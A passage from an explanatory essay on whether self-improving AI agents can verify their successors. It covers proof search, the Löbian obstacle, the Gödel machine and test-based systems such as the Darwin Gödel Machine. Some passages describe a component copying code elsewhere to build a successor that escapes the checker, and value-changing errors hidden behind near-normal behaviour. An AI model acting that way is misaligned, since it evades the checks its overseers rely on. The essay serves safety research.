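Blind search soon becomes hopeless as the strings get longer. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols, a length that takes up less than a page. Skipping ungrammatical strings would not help enough, because even if only two symbols were possible at each place, about 10³⁰¹ strings would remain. Extra time also helps little, since a machine that takes an hour to check every string of up to eight symbols needs another 49 hours to check the strings of nine.

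Checking a proof line by line takes much less computation than searching for one. The work of checking grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length, whereas the number of possible strings in a 50-symbol alphabet multiplies by 50 with each added symbol.

Complexity theory has a name for problems with this contrast. A problem is in P if a program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check that quickly. "Does φ have a proof in T of at most n symbols?" is in NP, because the proof itself is the evidence. (The time allowed here depends on n itself, not on the number of digits in n. Otherwise a seven-digit n could call for a proof millions of symbols long.)

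The problem is also NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. To see why, consider a puzzle with 300 switches and a list of rules such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off". The question is whether some setting of the switches obeys all the rules. There are about 10⁹⁰ settings. We can turn the puzzle into a question about proofs:

1. Let φ be the sentence "some setting obeys all the rules".
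2. If a setting works, we can write it down and check each rule, which gives a fairly short proof of φ.
3. If no setting works, φ is false, so a sound T has no proof of it.
4. So a fast way to tell whether φ has a short proof would solve the puzzle.

Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that every problem in NP can be translated into Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel had already asked how many steps a machine needs to find a proof. He wrote that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, it could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions.

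Whether P equals NP is still open. Theorists used to cite the Exponential Time Hypothesis to support estimates of how long such searches take. It stated that 3-SAT, a version of the switch puzzle with three switches in each rule, takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. It therefore no longer supports any lower bound on proof search.

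NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many useful theorems are not among them. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow notes that AI models now find proofs themselves, which he had not foreseen in 2022. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes one example, Anthropic's computer-checked proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. A parent with limited computation could use such a model as its suggester, but the model's success on other theorems doesn't guarantee that it will find the proof the parent needs before the deadline.

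The parent also can't use a sentence's length to compute how long to search for a proof before giving up. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. We could then decide whether any sentence was provable by checking all strings up to that length. No program can decide this for a theory like ZFC, so no such function exists. Even if the parent checks proofs of up to 2ⁿ symbols, or a tower of a thousand exponents, infinitely many theorems have only longer proofs.

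### Opinions about unproved sentences

By the deadline, the parent will have proved some sentences, refuted others and left the rest undecided. It can refuse to act without a proof, which is safe as long as doing nothing is harmless. If it is willing to act without one, it must be more than about 98 per cent sure of a pair before writing it, because the reward is $20 and the loss is $1,000. It therefore needs probabilities for sentences it has neither proved nor refuted.

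The usual theories of belief do not allow such probabilities. In standard logics of knowledge, an agent that knows φ and knows "if φ, then ψ" also knows ψ. An agent that knows the axioms therefore already knows every theorem, because this rule applies to each line of a proof. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. It goes back to the logic of knowledge that Jaakko Hintikka published in 1962.

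Probability theory makes the same assumption. The reference entry *Logical Uncertainty* points out that even ordinary updating on evidence depends on it. Suppose the parent finds a machine running one of two programs, and the machine displays a 7. The standard updating rule requires the probability that each program would display a 7. For a program with no random element, that probability is either 0 or 1. If each program takes a year to run and the parent must decide by Friday, it can't find out which value is correct.

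Soares and Fallenstein's *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, which MIRI released in 2015, described the missing ability to reason under logical uncertainty. A logically uncertain reasoner would know a programming language and a program, but not what the program outputs. The paper reported that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed.

A reasoner with limited computation has to assign probabilities to outcomes that are logically impossible. Suppose a program prints the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. According to MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, a good reasoner that has seen how evenly the known digits are spread should give about 10 per cent to each possible digit, although nine of the ten contradict the axioms of arithmetic. The reasoner can consider a wrong digit only because it hasn't worked out all the consequences, which would eventually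 include 0 = 1.

The parent's probabilities should also be consistent with each other. For example, if it has proved that two sentences can't both be true, their probabilities should not add up to more than 1. MIRI's researchers first found separate methods for learning from patterns and for respecting logical relations, and had difficulty combining them. Logical induction later did both, but its guarantees hold only in the long run and don't determine what the parent should believe at a particular time.

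### When to stop searching

The limited parent also has to decide how long to think. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that a pair is right. Writing the pair now has an expected value of

0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × $1,000 = −$31,

so it should not write the pair yet. Another hour of searching costs $2 in electricity. If the search has a 30 per cent chance of finding a proof that the pair is right, it is worth 0.30 × $20 − $2 = $4, and the parent should continue. If the chance is below 10 per cent, it should stop and leave the registers at 0.

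That chance is hard to estimate because the parent doesn't know how long the shortest proof is. If an hour of searching finds nothing, the proof may be slightly longer than expected, or there may be none. Making the estimate also takes time that the parent could have spent searching, and calculating whether to make the estimate takes still more. At some level the parent has to follow a simple rule, such as stopping after three hours, without first working out whether the rule is best.

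The parent must also consider these decisions when it judges a successor. A proof that the successor acts only on valid proofs shows that it will not write a wrong pair, but does not show that it will stop thinking in time to be useful.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

It might seem that the Löbian obstacle would disappear once computation was limited. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a real successor will use only proofs that fit in its memory. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof in T of at most k symbols. (A limit on the number of lines would not do, because a three-line proof could have a line too long for any physical computer.)

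For any given sentence φ and limit k, T *can* prove "if □ₖφ, then φ". If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, T proves φ. If it doesn't, T can prove that no such proof exists by checking every string of up to k symbols. For example, T can prove that if some proof of at most 1,000 symbols supports the wrong pair (5, 5), then the pair is right. The obvious way to prove this is to rule out about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings.

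The parent would prefer a single short argument that covers every limit. But "for every k, if □ₖφ, then φ" means the same as "if φ has a proof of any length, then φ", and Löb's theorem rules out proving that when φ is false. A single argument might still work, but only for sentences that mention the limit, such as "a successor with limit k will write a correct pair".

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which appeared in a journal in 2019, extends the theorem to these sentences. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function. Suppose T proves:

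For every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k).

Then there is some threshold such that T proves p(k) for every k above it.

The result depends on four conditions about T and one about f:

- T can express every computable function.
- T can write a number with about as many symbols as the number has digits. It writes 5 as 101 in binary, for example, not as SSSSS0.
- T allows abbreviations, so that a proof has to spell out a long number only once.
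- If a sentence has a proof of ℓ symbols, T can prove this fact in at most some fixed multiple of ℓ symbols.
- f(k) grows faster than the number of digits in k.

The argument follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem, but each statement that something is provable now has a limit on the length of the proof. For instance, if φ → ψ has a proof of a symbols and φ has a proof of b symbols, then ψ has a proof of at most a + b + c symbols, where c is a constant. The self-referring sentence must include k, which takes only as many symbols as k has digits. For large k, the whole argument therefore fits within the limit f(k).

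Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, show that the fourth condition can be much weaker. They use a particular theory, Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom about two possible actions, and don't need abbreviations. They prove a limit that grows like the 16th power of ℓ, in place of the fixed multiple. They set f(k) equal to k and conclude that, for every k above some threshold, p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. They checked the result in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

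The argument applies the 16th power only to proofs whose length grows like a power of the number of digits in k, so the result is smaller than k once k is large enough. In the simplest case, such a proof has exactly as many symbols as k has binary digits. If k has 100 binary digits, the 16th power of 100 is 10³², which is more than k itself. With 200 digits, the power is about 7 × 10³⁶, while k is about 10⁶⁰. The theorem guarantees that some threshold exists, but a real machine's limit might be far below it.

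Two FairBots with the same large limit therefore cooperate, as unlimited ones do. The natural guess is that both searches reach the limit and fail, because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Critch had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the result without hints, and all of them were wrong at first.

### Trusting a successor with a smaller limit

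Duclaux and colleagues also show that proving a search will fail can take more computation than the search itself. We can turn their example into a successor with two registers. It searches all proofs of up to k symbols for one showing that it will leave the registers at 0. If it finds one, it writes (1, 1), which costs $1,000. Otherwise, it leaves the registers unchanged.

1. If the successor found such a proof, it would write (1, 1), so T would have proved a falsehood.
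2. T is sound, so the successor finds no proof and leaves the registers at 0.
3. The successor is therefore harmless, but any proof of this has more than k symbols.

A parent that is also limited to k symbols can't prove that this successor is harmless, but a parent with a high enough limit can, by following the search to its end. No limit would let a parent prove this way that the earlier successor, which searches forever for a proof of 0 = 1, is harmless.

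For less contrived successors, the parent could rely on a proof that T has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols, where n is slightly larger than the successor's limit. T can prove this for any particular n. Duclaux and colleagues cite a result of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that the length of such a proof must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n, possibly a fractional one. Nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough.

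The same question affects PrudentBot, which needs a stronger theory for one of its two proofs when proof search is unlimited. Duclaux and colleagues study a version that uses the same theory and a limit of k symbols for both proofs. It cooperates with its copy if the required proof that a search fails fits within k symbols, and defects otherwise.

Suppose, for illustration, that the proof needed to approve a successor is as long as the square of the successor's own limit on proof length. A parent with a limit of 10¹⁶ symbols could approve a successor with a limit of 10⁸, which could approve one with 10⁴, then 100, then 10. The limit shrinks with each successor, just as the axioms weaken in the countdown of theories. Shorter proofs would allow more successors before the limit ran out, and it remains open whether proofs could be short enough for ordinary successors to keep nearly the same limit.

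A fixed limit can therefore make the obstacle possible to overcome, given enough computation. But the agents in this theory are meant to improve themselves, and one of the simplest ways to do so is to acquire more memory. If the parent doesn't know how much memory its successor will eventually have, it needs an argument that covers every limit, and Löb's theorem applies again.

### Three rules for choosing a plan

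Even an agent with reliable proofs and probabilities needs a rule for choosing among the plans it has time to consider. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff compare three rules: maximising, satisficing (accepting any plan above a threshold) and improving on the current plan. The example of an asteroid heading for Earth shows how they differ.

Suppose the asteroid will arrive in 1,000 hours. The current plan is to do nothing, which gives people a 10 per cent chance of surviving. After three hours of thought the agent finds a plan that would raise this to 60 per cent, and after eight hours it finds one that would raise it to 90 per cent. It can prepare the 60 per cent plan and still switch to the 90 per cent plan.

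| Rule | What the agent does | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise: act only on a plan shown to be the best possible | Keeps comparing plans until the asteroid arrives | 10% |
| Satisfice with a threshold of 50% | Accepts the first plan and stops looking | 60% |
| Satisfice with a threshold of 95% | Rejects both plans | 10% |
| Improve on the current plan | Adopts the first plan, then switches to the second | 90% |

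The maximiser fails because it must show that its plan is at least as good as every other possible plan. A spacecraft design with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ versions. A more practical maximiser would choose the best plan it had found by some deadline, but it would need a separate rule for setting the deadline.

The satisficer's result depends on the threshold, which its designers had to choose without knowing about the asteroid. Before anyone saw the asteroid, doing nothing might easily have met a threshold of 95 per cent. Afterwards no available plan meets it, so the agent rejects even a plan that would multiply the chance of survival by nine. The improver avoids this problem because it compares each plan with what would happen without it.

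Satisficing also permits wasteful successors. A parent with a threshold of 50 per cent that already has the 90 per cent plan could hand control to a successor that would switch to the 60 per cent one, since that is still above the threshold. An improver would reject this successor. It can approve a successor if it proves that the successor will never do worse than the inherited plan. Fallenstein and Soares's agent seeks this kind of guarantee with its fallback policy. Unlike a maximiser, an improver doesn't have to prove that no better successor exists, but it still has to trust the successor's proofs.

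But improving step by step can lead the agent to a bad choice that it can't undo. Suppose that after one hour it finds a plan that uses the only available rocket and has an 11 per cent chance of success. Doing nothing for the full 1,000 hours has a 10 per cent chance, so an agent that accepts any improvement launches the rocket. It then can't carry out the 90 per cent plan it would have found seven hours later. To avoid this, the agent should compare launching now with waiting and thinking further. If it expects further thought to produce a plan with at least a 50 per cent chance of success, it should keep the rocket. This requires it to estimate how good its later decisions will be before it knows what they are.

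## Whether the ideal case is a guide to building real systems

Neither the theorists nor their critics expect a practical AI system to choose its successor by searching through every possible proof. They disagree about whether systems that reason in other ways face the same difficulties as an ideal prover.

### A cannonball without air resistance

Yudkowsky's *Unbounded analysis* compares the parent's problem to firing a cannonball around a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere. That calculation isn't enough to launch a real rocket, but anyone who can't do it doesn't understand how things stay in orbit. The model of a parent that searches for proofs is likewise a way to find gaps in people's understanding, not a design for an AI system.

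A simplified model can leave out the problem it was meant to explain. For example, a parent that can simulate its successor exactly can easily trust it, but the parent must then be larger than the successor. The essay's remedy is to turn the objection into a new requirement, which is how the Vingean principle entered the model. A symbol can also hide the difficulty. Someone could write that a chess program should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" without explaining how to calculate goodness, and a programmer would get stuck on that line. Nobody can run an unbounded program to expose such a gap, so the essay recommends asking whether someone could at least write the code.

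The essay accepts that the Löbian obstacle may come from the use of logic and may not affect agents that reason with probabilities. In that case, the model gives supporters of probability a precise problem to solve. Fallenstein and Soares went further in 2014 and argued that many of the difficulties would reappear without formal proof. Their main evidence was the procrastination paradox, which also affects Christiano's probabilistic system. The paradox is good evidence that any kind of agent can trust its later self too much. The Löbian obstacle is that an agent trusts its later self too little, and the paradox is weaker evidence that this will happen to agents that don't use formal proof, because Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilities.

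### What reviewers said in 2016

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, asked eight outside experts and four of its own technical advisers to assess recent MIRI papers anonymously. Soares (2016) published many of their criticisms, with replies, in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. One of the papers implemented a form of self-trust in a theorem prover. Before the reviews, Soares had predicted a 55 per cent chance that the advisers would rate the paper's importance for AI risk as "bad".

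One adviser doubted that the obstacle would matter, because real agents would use rules of thumb and turn to logic only where it helped. Soares replied that a rule of thumb approximates some ideal method, and if the ideal method fails, the approximation probably will too. Deep Blue's partial search worked well partly because a full search would have produced perfect play. But an agent that trusts itself because of its past record may not be approximating a prover, so Soares has not shown that it would meet the same obstacle.

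Another adviser expected no such problem for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. Soares mostly agreed and noted that people usually manage to trust themselves. MIRI aimed to turn that intuition into a theory, and its work on logical induction was one result. Soares thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make a very capable system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning. Soares was also more hopeful than the advisers that basic research could change which kind of system people build first.

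An adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence*, a MIRI paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, objected to guarantees that hold only in the long run. A system could meet such a guarantee and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. The adviser preferred research on how a particular system behaves now. Q-learning, a common method of learning from rewards, tends to overestimate how good a situation is. A version called double Q-learning corrects this and has improved the performance of working systems. Soares agreed that such research was valuable but expected others to do it without MIRI's help. For anyone deciding whether to trust an existing system, the double Q-learning result is more useful than a theorem about long-run behavior, because it identifies an error the system makes.

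In an appendix to Soares's comments, Yudkowsky predicted that any technique that reached a real system would have a simple core, explainable in about three paragraphs, and that the complicated parts of the theory would not carry over. The infinite sequences of theories seem unlikely to meet this standard. The division between an untrusted suggester and a trusted verifier meets it easily, and engineers can already build it.

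### Trust based on evidence

One of the advisers endorsed an argument from Paul Christiano's Arbital essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. Christiano imagines an agent that shares our values, estimates unknown quantities as well as we do, and is considering whether to build a successor. He argues that how well things will go if the successor exists is one more unknown quantity, so the agent will not predictably overvalue or undervalue the successor and needs no special theory of self-trust. He concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem of stable self-improvement on the way to human-level AI, or can leave it to such an AI.

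One could object that a long series of rewrites requires extremely high confidence in each one. Christiano replies that the series may be short. Ten changes that each improve efficiency by 30 per cent multiply it by 1.3¹⁰, or nearly 14, and the improved system can then redo the earlier design work better. Earlier versions can also monitor later ones. The most worrying errors would have to change the system's aims while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended, and Christiano considers these much easier to avoid than errors in general.

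But even a short series of changes needs reliable steps. If each of ten changes has an independent 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious undetected error, the chance of at least one is almost 10 per cent. Christiano's argument also assumes an agent that already estimates well and has the right values. The parent has to estimate the value of choices that its successor has not yet made, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport had to assume that an agent could do something similar. So Christiano's essay gives a reason to study good estimation instead of formal self-trust, but it does not explain how to build an agent that estimates well enough.

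### A top level that never changes

Another way to avoid the obstacle is to let an agent improve everything except the part that approves its changes. Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. The system accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that the update will protect the file until the next replacement. The system also checks that the update either leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged or removes it. Engineers then have to show only once that the proof checker is sound. They can do this from outside, with a stronger theory than the checker uses, so the operating system never has to prove that its own logic is sound.

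In 2016, a reviewer suggested to MIRI an agent made of separate modules that it could improve under fixed conditions. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found it did not help. MIRI wanted to understand agents that can reconsider every part of themselves, and keeping one part fixed leaves that question unanswered. Leaving it unanswered may be sensible for someone who only wants a safe system.

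But the fixed part has to be right from the start. If engineers find a bug in the proof checker, the system cannot approve the correction by its own rules, so people must install it. The rest of the system must also be able to act only through the checker. A capable component that could copy code to another computer might build a successor there that the checker never examined.

### The Gödel machine

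Jürgen Schmidhuber rejected any such fixed part in a design that predates the work at MIRI by about ten years. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the design in detail. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite all of its own software. It starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can use any existing method, however poor. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite that is provably worth making, using axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the initial software and whatever the designers know about the environment.

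Before it rewrites itself, the machine must prove a target theorem, which states that switching to the new program at a particular time has higher expected utility than continuing with the present one. The theorem has to specify a time because the machine keeps running while it searches. When it finds a proof, it checks that this time has not passed. The new program may have a different utility function, but only if the change has higher expected utility under the old one.

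The target theorem is more demanding than it looks because continuing with the present program includes continuing to search. Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns $5 an hour, and ten more hours of searching would lead it to a program that earns $10 an hour.

| Choice | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Never rewrite | 100 × $5 | $500 |
| Switch now to a program that earns $7 an hour and stops searching | 100 × $7 | $700 |
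| Keep the present program and continue searching | 10 × $5 + 90 × $10 | $950 |
| Switch now to a program that earns $7 an hour and continues searching | 10 × $7 + 90 × $10 | $970 |

The machine should reject the $7 program that stops searching, even though it earns more than the present one. It should accept the version that continues the search, but it has to prove this before it has found the $10 program.

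This comparison is the basis of Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. Whenever the machine rewrites itself, that rewrite is better than waiting for any other that its search would produce later. The machine can't get stuck by accepting a small improvement that blocks a larger one, since it would have had to prove that the larger one was not worth waiting for. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine becomes the best possible program, because a much better program may exist whose value can't be proved from the axioms. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore such a program.

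The theorem as stated also assumes only that the axioms are consistent. This is too weak, because a false axiom about the environment could lead the machine to make a harmful rewrite without producing a contradiction.

### How the machine divides its time

The proof searcher runs alongside the problem solver, so the machine can earn rewards before it has proved anything. Its utility function accounts for the resources used by all computation, including the search, and one of the simplest rewrites changes how much time the searcher and solver each get. Schmidhuber imagines a machine at 8:00 in the evening with an empty fridge and shops that close at 8:30. It has no time to find the best route, but it can adopt a small rewrite that sends it out at once and work out the details later. A machine with a lifetime of 100 years might instead spend ten of them building faster hardware, if it could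 prove that this would be worthwhile.

The searcher runs programs that write proofs, rather than trying all proofs in order of length, because a short program can sometimes produce a very long proof. Longer programs get a smaller share of the time. In a language with two instructions, a program of ten instructions gets about 1/1,024 of the time. If that program needs one second to write the proof, the search takes roughly 1,024 seconds, or 17 minutes. If the shortest suitable program has 100 instructions, the same calculation gives about 4 × 10²² years.

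Schmidhuber proves that this search is optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant can be as large as in this example. The Gödel machine might be able to prove that a faster search method is worth adopting, but it must first find that proof with the slow one. Like the ideal parent, it requires a proof before any rewrite, but its computation is limited, so in practice it might never rewrite itself.

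### Whether it could approve its own rewrites

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine also faces the Löbian obstacle. In their terms, it is a suggester–verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a suggester–verifier agent. It therefore cannot prove that a new version with the same theory will reason soundly, though it could prove this of a version with a weaker theory.

They also find a stranger difficulty in the comparison with doing nothing:

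1. The machine must prove that a rewrite is better than staying as it is.
2. It cannot prove that its own theory is consistent.
3. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could find a proof in favour of any action at all.
4. By luck, that action might be the best one possible.
5. So the machine cannot rule out that staying as it is would lead to the best possible result, and it cannot prove that the rewrite is better.

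Schmidhuber's alternative target theorem requires only that a rewrite be at least as good as leaving the machine unchanged, but this difficulty remains. If the unchanged machine might do as well as possible, the rewrite would have to be provably optimal.

Some environments are simple enough for that. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the most by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial software would first spend a long time preparing. A short proof could show that pressing the lever at once is better than anything the initial software might do. The machine might also approve a rewrite that makes a subroutine faster without changing its results, by comparing the two versions step by step. The obstacle is most serious for rewrites whose value depends on good decisions the new version has yet to make, which are the ones that matter most to a self-improving system.

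### "If provable, then true" in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar put part of the theory into working software. They used HOL4, a program that builds and checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL), which can make statements about functions and sets as well as about numbers. They distinguish outer HOL, the logic in which HOL4 works, from inner HOL, a copy that outer HOL describes as a mathematical object. Their software proves statements of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ" in three stages:

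1. By an earlier theorem, everything that inner HOL proves is true in every model of its axioms.
2. The software constructs a particular model and proves that φ has the same meaning in the model as in outer HOL.
3. So if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in the model, and therefore true in outer HOL.

The model has to contain numbers, functions on numbers, functions on those functions, and so on. To make it large enough, Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. The existence of this kind of infinite size also guarantees the consistency of the countdown from T₇ to T₀. With this assumption, outer HOL can prove the statement even when φ is false. This is compatible with Löb's theorem because inner HOL lacks the assumption and is therefore weaker.

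A parent could use the method to trust a successor that reasons in plain HOL. But if the successor also had to assume an inaccessible cardinal to trust its own successor, the parent would have to assume two. In general, trusting a proof that assumes n such cardinals requires assuming n + 1.

To let the rewrites continue, Fallenstein and Kumar also implemented model polymorphism, the method of proving safety for an unspecified number of steps. An update must come with a proof that, for every number t, t nested cardinals are enough to guarantee safety through t further updates. The parent assumes t + 1 cardinals to trust this proof. The extra cardinal covers the update it is about to make, and the next version can use the same argument. The construction assumes that, for every finite number, there are that many nested cardinals. A still larger infinite size, a Mahlo cardinal, would guarantee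 a model in which this is true. Set theorists often study Mahlo cardinals, but an engineer may not want a file's protection to depend on one.

The software has about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. It does not include a program that rewrites itself, which Fallenstein and Kumar left to future work. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy said the system also seemed to have no working checker inside HOL for the proofs an update would supply. Soares agreed and reported that Kumar was leading a follow-up project, which was going slowly because HOL needed more development. The work keeps the ideal parent's formal proofs about its successor but omits the proof search and the agent. It showed that a computer can carry out the reasoning, which until then had existed only on paper.

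Milawa, another theorem prover that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, has a simpler rule. It can replace its entire proof checker if someone proves that the new one accepts only statements the old one could already prove. This does not require a proof that either checker is sound. Fallenstein and Kumar hoped to allow new checkers that prove more than the old ones, and soundness matters for these.

### Tests in place of proofs

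Most recent self-improving systems do not use proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), judges each rewrite by how well the new version performs on programming tasks. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system is beneficial. A search tool, for example, might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how each agent's language model was trained.

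The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few working descendants.
2. The agent examines records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature, which creates a new agent.
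4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, with more tasks for more promising agents.
5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

A new agent does not have to score higher than its parent to be kept in the archive, because a change that does not help now may make a useful one possible later. The Gödel machine, by contrast, changes itself only when it can prove that the change is better than continuing to search.

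After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes included better editing tools and ways for the agent to review its own work. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, and another that always built on the latest agent instead of keeping an archive. Both did worse, which suggests that self-modification and the archive each contributed.

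The language model and the procedure for choosing agents from the archive never changed. The system therefore has a fixed top level, though not a checker that guarantees safety. Later systems have fewer fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit their own self-modification procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of whole clades, each consisting of an agent and its descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's idea that a rewrite should also be good for the rewrites that follow.

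These systems still have a parent create its own successor, but they drop the requirement to justify the successor before running it. The Darwin Gödel Machine can do this because its agents run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little harm. In the register example, the parent would let the successor write wrong pairs with pretend money. Testing is a good way to find common errors, but a successor that handled every test correctly and wrote (5, 5) for one untested request would still pass. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) notes that systems of this kind improve their benchmark scores without proving anything, and examines when a self-modified agent will still do well on new cases.

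*The Self-Improvement Problem* helps explain what such systems gain by giving up proof. No program can approve all real improvements and nothing else, and the paper extends this result to programs that choose at random and have a small chance of error. If each evaluation has a limit and there are finitely many proposals, a program can approve exactly the improvements by testing every proposal. But this guarantees only that the successor scores higher on the chosen tasks in the time allowed, not that it is better overall.

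*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise between proof and ordinary testing. Its system adopts a change only if a statistical test supports it, and it limits the total risk of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement. If the limit is 5 per cent, for example, the first test might have a 2.5 per cent chance of error, the second 1.25 per cent, and so on, so the total never passes 5 per cent however many rewrites the parent makes. Later changes therefore need stronger evidence, and the system will miss some real improvements. The guarantee covers only the objective that the tests measure.

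### A small checker for a language model's proposals

Amin returns to proof but leaves the search for proofs to an untrusted program. The 2026 paper is about reflection in programming languages, the ability of a program to inspect and change the rules by which it runs. Researchers built languages with this ability in the 1980s and found them very hard to reason about. Ordinarily, we can replace 2 + 3 with 5 in a program without changing the result. But if other parts of the program can read the code, they can tell the two apart, and the replacement may change the result.

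Amin argues that the situation has changed because proof checkers have become practical for large programs and language models can now propose a change together with a proof that it is acceptable. Amin calls self-modification through a small trusted gate "reasonable reflection." The gate may require a full proof or something weaker, such as a record of a sandbox test, so the same arrangement could also govern systems that rely on tests.

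Amin gives an example, with proofs checked in Lean, of a language whose rules can change only if old results stay the same. If each change preserves those results, the system can go through any number of changes without losing its original behaviour. Like Milawa's rule, the test for each change compares the new version with the old one, so it does not require a proof that its own logic is sound.

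Preserving old behaviour is a narrower aim than reaching a goal. Nobody had to show that the rule making (2 3 4) mean 2 × 3 × 4 was useful. The expression had no valid result before, so the new rule could give it almost any meaning. Suppose a program had relied on such an expression causing an error, for instance to stop a machine when it received a faulty command. The gate's proof might not protect that program unless the designers included the error in the gate's policy.

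Amin's design keeps the ideal parent's verifier and, like the ideal parent, accepts proofs from any source, but it gives up exhaustive search. The example's claims are limited to the program itself. The gates can change, but the proof checker remains trusted throughout. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate can never work together, and what logic can prove about a system that keeps changing its own gates.
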